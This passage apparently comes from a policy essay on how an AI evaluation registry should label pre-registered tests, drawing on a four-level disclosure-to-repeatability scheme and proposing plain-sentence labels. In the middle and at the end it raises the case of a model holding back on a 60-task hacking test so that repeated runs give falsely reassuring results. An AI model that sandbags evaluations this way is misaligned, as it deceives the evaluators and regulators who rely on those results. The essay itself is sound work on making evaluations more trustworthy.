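Whether this reply succeeds depends a good deal on what the registry prints beside each entry. A single "pre-registered" badge would be a mistake, because all 27 of the psychology studies had one, including the nine that disclosed none of their deviations. The label would also need to be easy to understand. Hardly anyone knew what the economists' coloured clocks meant, although they were accurate.

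Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, offer a more informative scheme. It is meant for uplift studies and has four levels:

- Disclosure: the researchers say whether they pre-registered the study, shared their data and so on, and how.
- Sharing: they put the plan, data and code where others can use them.
- Verification: an independent party confirms that all this is true, including that the plan was complete and had a date earlier than the data.
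- Repeatability: others rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or repeat the study with new participants.

Researchers may make stronger claims at higher levels. Most of the failures described above would pass the first level but fail the third. The fourth is demanding for good reason, as Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its figures. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their framework improves research, and that smaller teams may lack the resources to follow it.

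Even the top level is little evidence that a test can detect a danger. If a model holds back, ten teams could repeat the 60-task test and all get the same falsely reassuring result. Kelly and colleagues treat whether a study measures the ability it is supposed to measure as a separate question. A registry should also separate this question from the level, with labels written as plain sentences.

| What the label says | What somebody has confirmed |
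|---|---|
| "The developer filed this plan after starting the test." | The entry is a disclosure only |
| "This plan existed on 2 March. Nobody has checked for earlier runs." | The timestamp |
| "Company records show no run before 2 March." | An evaluator with inside access searched the records |
| "The report differs from the plan in three places." | A reviewer compared the two and listed the differences |
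| "Another team repeated this test and got a similar result." | The result doesn't depend on who ran the test |

Each entry should carry the same sentence beneath whichever of these apply: "The registry has not assessed whether this test could detect the danger." If outside experts have reviewed the design, the label should name them and link to their reviews. Batalis suggests asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. The developer could answer each question in one line. For the hacking test, the answers might be "how many of 60 practice targets the model broke into" and "whether it could break into similar targets, if it was trying".

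Developers will want to quote only the favorable part of a label. The registry could require in its terms of use that anyone citing an entry reproduce the full label, including the sentence about what nobody has assessed, and it could mark the entries of developers who don't. Some readers will still skip that sentence, but journalists and regulators are more likely to read it, and they can ask the developer why it believes the model was trying during the evaluation.
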